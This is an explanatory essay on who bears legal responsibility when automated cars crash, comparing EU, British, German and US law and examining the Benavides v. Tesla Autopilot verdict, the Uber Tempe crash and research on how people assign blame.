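A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed object is not always a defect, because people are not entitled to expect a machine to see perfectly. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, any recall and its ability to keep learning. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as automatic emergency braking is, failing to prevent it also counts against the product.

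Releasing a better version of the software does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Even if the carmaker's new software detects the lorry in a replay of the crash, the claimant still needs to show that the old software was less safe than people could expect.

#### When the cause still matters in Europe

Under Article 11, a carmaker can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the car. This defence may work if a stone cracked a lens or a garage misaligned a camera. The carmaker cannot use it for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates that remain under its control, so it is still responsible if its update in the car's third year made the network worse at detecting pedestrians.

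A carmaker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It might argue that no test could have revealed a particular blind spot in its network. That argument is harder to make once similar crashes are public, and for software the carmaker still controls, knowledge gained after the sale counts too. Member states may restrict or remove this defence.

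A garage that only replaces a windscreen would probably not become a "manufacturer" under the directive. To become one, it would have to modify the product substantially, for example by changing its original purpose or performance and increasing the risk, and then put it on the market or into service. The injured person can still sue the garage for negligence under national law.

#### Evidence and presumptions

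The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. With a self-driving car, the defendant holds most of the evidence about the defect and the link. Article 9 therefore requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. They can also order a company to present the material in an understandable form, which could mean an annotated video instead of millions of lines of log data.

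If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if:

- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. For example, if a family shows that a car drove into a visible lorry without braking, the carmaker might have to prove that neither the network nor the camera was defective. The carmaker can rebut any of these presumptions, and well-kept sensor data would be the best way to do so.

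The presumptions also change who suffers when data are missing, because a carmaker that records little may have nothing to rebut them with.

### Britain: protection for the user in charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is a "user in charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is on. The user in charge can take control but does not have to watch the road, and does not commit an offence because of the way the car drives itself. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the carmaker or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

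The protection has limits. If the car issues a transition demand (the Act's term for a takeover request), the user must take over within the transition period. Once that period ends, the user can again be responsible for the driving. The user also keeps non-driving duties, such as having insurance and a roadworthy car.

A user who was lawfully reading is not criminally liable when the car fails to brake because of a silent model error. Liability is less clear when the cameras are muddy, because the user may have ignored a demand to take over, and it may also matter who should have kept the car roadworthy.

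Compensation is handled separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to identify the faulty component first. An owner who knowingly fails to install a safety-critical software update can lose some of this cover.

In 2025 the British government planned to fully implement the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. The Act's protection does not cover level 2 systems.

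### Germany: a right to look away, with conditions

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn their attention from the road while a highly automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to take back control without delay if the system prompts them to, or if they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

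The second duty partly covers failures that trigger no warning. A driver who ignores thick fog or a loud impact may be at fault even if the car gives no warning. But if the car fails to detect a lorry on a clear road, a driver who is lawfully looking away has no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

German law requires the car to record the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a technical fault. These records are ordinarily kept for six months, or for three years if there was an accident. They can settle who was driving, but they would not show a model error that the system did not detect.

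In Germany, a car's registered keeper is generally liable to victims without proof of carelessness. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. For driverless vehicles, rules from 2021 require the keeper to maintain the vehicle and provide a human technical supervisor, who can remotely switch it off or approve a manoeuvre.

### US states: tickets and damages follow different rules

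The United States has no single liability law for automated cars. State laws often name an operator so that police know whom to cite, but these laws do not settle who pays for an injury. Under Florida traffic law, an engaged automated driving system counts as the operator of a fully autonomous vehicle, even if a person is on board. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

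Those rules do not cover level 2 systems such as Autopilot, where the person behind the wheel is legally the driver. For years this helped Tesla in court. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver, which worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. The victims in *Benavides v. Tesla*, however, were bystanders.

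### Benavides v. Tesla: the car detected the obstacle

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car to 62 mph (100 km/h), above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

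According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The crash therefore did not result from a misidentification. The car gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert, which the driver was unlikely to notice because he was looking at the floor.

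Tesla said it had designed the emergency braking to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. The parties also disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the braking.

An annotated video made from the car's data shows it detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away. If that was the first detection, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 100 km/h to about 23 km/h. A driver who needed one second to respond to an alarm would still have hit the Tahoe at about 75 km/h. But McGee accepted that if he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 100 km/h.

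#### Which claims reached the jury

Judge Beth Bloom let the design-defect claim go to trial. The claimants' experts mainly criticised Autopilot for letting drivers use it on roads Tesla had not designed it for, doing too little to keep them attentive, and letting them exceed the cruise control's speed limit while the steering stayed on. The claimants pointed out that Cadillac already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads.

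The judge rejected the manufacturing-defect claim. The claimants had argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. She held that such a claim requires something to have gone wrong in making the particular car, and there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. On that reasoning, an ordinary model error shared by a whole fleet would be a question of design, but a copy of the network corrupted when the factory installed it in one car might still be a manufacturing defect.

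The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road. The judge considered the narrower danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and found that a jury could reasonably think this danger was not obvious. McGee had described Autopilot as a "copilot" that he expected to avoid crashes.

The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The judge treated them as more like instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The owner's manual did mention those risks, but McGee had not read it. Not reading the manual would usually defeat the claim, but here the jury could consider whether Tesla had made it too hard to find on the touchscreen.

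#### The missing crash data

The video was nearly lost. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers moments after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in the central database.

For years Tesla said it did not have the data. In October 2024, a hacker working for the claimants examined a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory and found the data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. The company's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" and denied that Tesla had meant to hide it.

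The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted intentionally, but ordered it to pay the cost of recovering the data. Under the new EU directive, a court would presume that a company's product was defective if the company failed to disclose relevant evidence, whatever its reason.

Both sides used the video. The claimants' argument concerned the car's design, and the video showed that the car had detected people and planned a path through them. Tesla argued about the driver's conduct, using the video to show how long McGee had had to react.

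#### Damages and appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports.

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's 33% share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | Tesla pays all |

The verdict against Tesla totaled about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. McGee had already settled separately with the claimants.

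Under Article 13 of the EU directive, by contrast, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. If a court found the car defective and used the same figures, a bystander could claim the full $129 million in compensation from the carmaker, which could then try to recover some of it from the driver. Only the injured person's own fault, or the fault of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the award.

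Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, that no car in 2019 could have prevented it, and that evidence about the data and Elon Musk's statements had prejudiced the jury. The judge refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Carrier Management, 2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and argues against any duty to add features that were not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve punitive damages when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

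Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the limit on punitive damages. Tesla says that Florida limits them to three times the compensation after the reduction for McGee's share, or about $128 million. If the limit were based on the full compensation, it would be $387 million, and the jury's $200 million award would fall within it. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply the lower limit.

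A Florida state appeals court reached a conflicting decision in a case over the death of Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach in 2019. It ruled that the jury could not consider punitive damages, EVMagz reports. Tesla calls the evidence in the two cases materially identical. Even if Tesla wins on punitive damages, the finding that it was 33% responsible could stand.

### Tempe: one crash, several kinds of responsibility

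The 2018 Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle, ended very differently in court. Ryan and colleagues used it to show how the word "responsible" combines several ideas:

- *Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a job, such as watching the road.
- *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to what happened.
- *Legal responsibility* means facing punishment, a court order or a duty to pay.
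- *Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame.

In one method, analysts write each relationship as "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and an occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. The analysts draw a diagram of who had which task, then mark how each task went wrong with a word such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient", and trace the effects on everyone else. In Tempe, the automated system's collision warning was late, which left the safety driver less time to do her own task.

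| Finding | Actor | Contributed to the crash? | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not watch the road | Safety driver | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Did little to monitor the driver's attention | Uber | Yes | Not tested in court |
| Analysed the risks of an experimental system poorly | Uber | Yes | Not tested in court |
| Switched off the car's own automatic braking | Uber | Yes | Not tested in court |
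| Had a weak safety culture | Uber | Yes | Not tested in court |
| Lacked oversight of automated vehicles | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability. Four of the six contributions in the table were Uber's, but only the driver was convicted. That count does not measure how much each contribution mattered, and the settlement may have cost Uber a good deal. The settlement also left the civil law untested, which Ryan and colleagues regard as a missed opportunity.

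The automated system contributed to the crash, but it is not a legal person or a moral agent, so it could not be guilty or blameworthy. Responsibility must therefore fall on people or companies, but it is hard to assign when many engineers, suppliers and managers each made a small decision. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture, but list its poor risk analysis only as a cause, because staff may have been under heavy pressure. They acknowledge that such moral judgments can be highly subjective.

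### Whom the public blames

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

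The second result matches level 2 driving, where a crash usually requires the car to miss something and the driver not to correct it. Awad and colleagues warn that the public may therefore react too weakly to faulty automation, and that juries may be a poor way to set its safety standards. The Miami jury also put most of the blame on the human, but its award does not seem like a weak reaction.

Other evidence suggests that people judge machines more harshly. Liu and Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that people assigned more blame and responsibility for a crash caused by the automation than for the same crash caused by the human. The findings are compatible, because a machine that errs alone is a different case from one whose human partner also failed.

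Both experiments varied whether the human or the machine had erred, but neither compared a blocked camera with an AI model error. People might be more forgiving of a driver whose car had a hidden computing fault than of one who had ignored mud on the lens, but this is a guess. People's responses to short written stories may also differ from the verdicts of jurors who have heard three weeks of evidence and seen the victims.

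### Do drivers absorb blame that belongs to the system?

Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for system outputs that they did not create and may not understand well. A level 2 driver cannot inspect the network, choose its training data or know which vehicles it tends to miss. The carmaker benefits from selling a system that seems to need little attention, while a sentence in the manual leaves the driver responsible for every error.

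The simulator experiments support part of this argument, since even alert drivers missed some silent failures. People may be unable to pay constant attention even when the law makes them responsible for it.

Drivers can, however, supervise the system. McGee testified that he knew it was his job to detect the stop sign, and nothing prevented him from looking up. Some drivers also override the system. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found a Tesla driver in a fatal Texas crash had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot.

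Tesla also argues that if a carmaker must pay whenever a reckless driver misuses a safety feature, it may not offer the feature, and people the feature would have saved may die. This risk is real for a feature such as emergency braking, which helps a person who is already driving. The argument is less convincing as a defence of letting drivers use automated steering on roads that the manual excludes, because restricting automated steering to suitable roads would have left emergency braking in place.

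Florida law allows both arguments to succeed, because an injury can have several legal causes. The share of blame a driver deserves depends partly on what an attentive person could have done. Eleven seconds of clear road before a stop sign is ample time to react, but nobody could fulfil the driver's duty if the car swerved towards a barrier half a second before impact.

Responsibility also depends on the period examined. The parties in Miami agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in its last five seconds. But over the previous three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he could restore it by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access.
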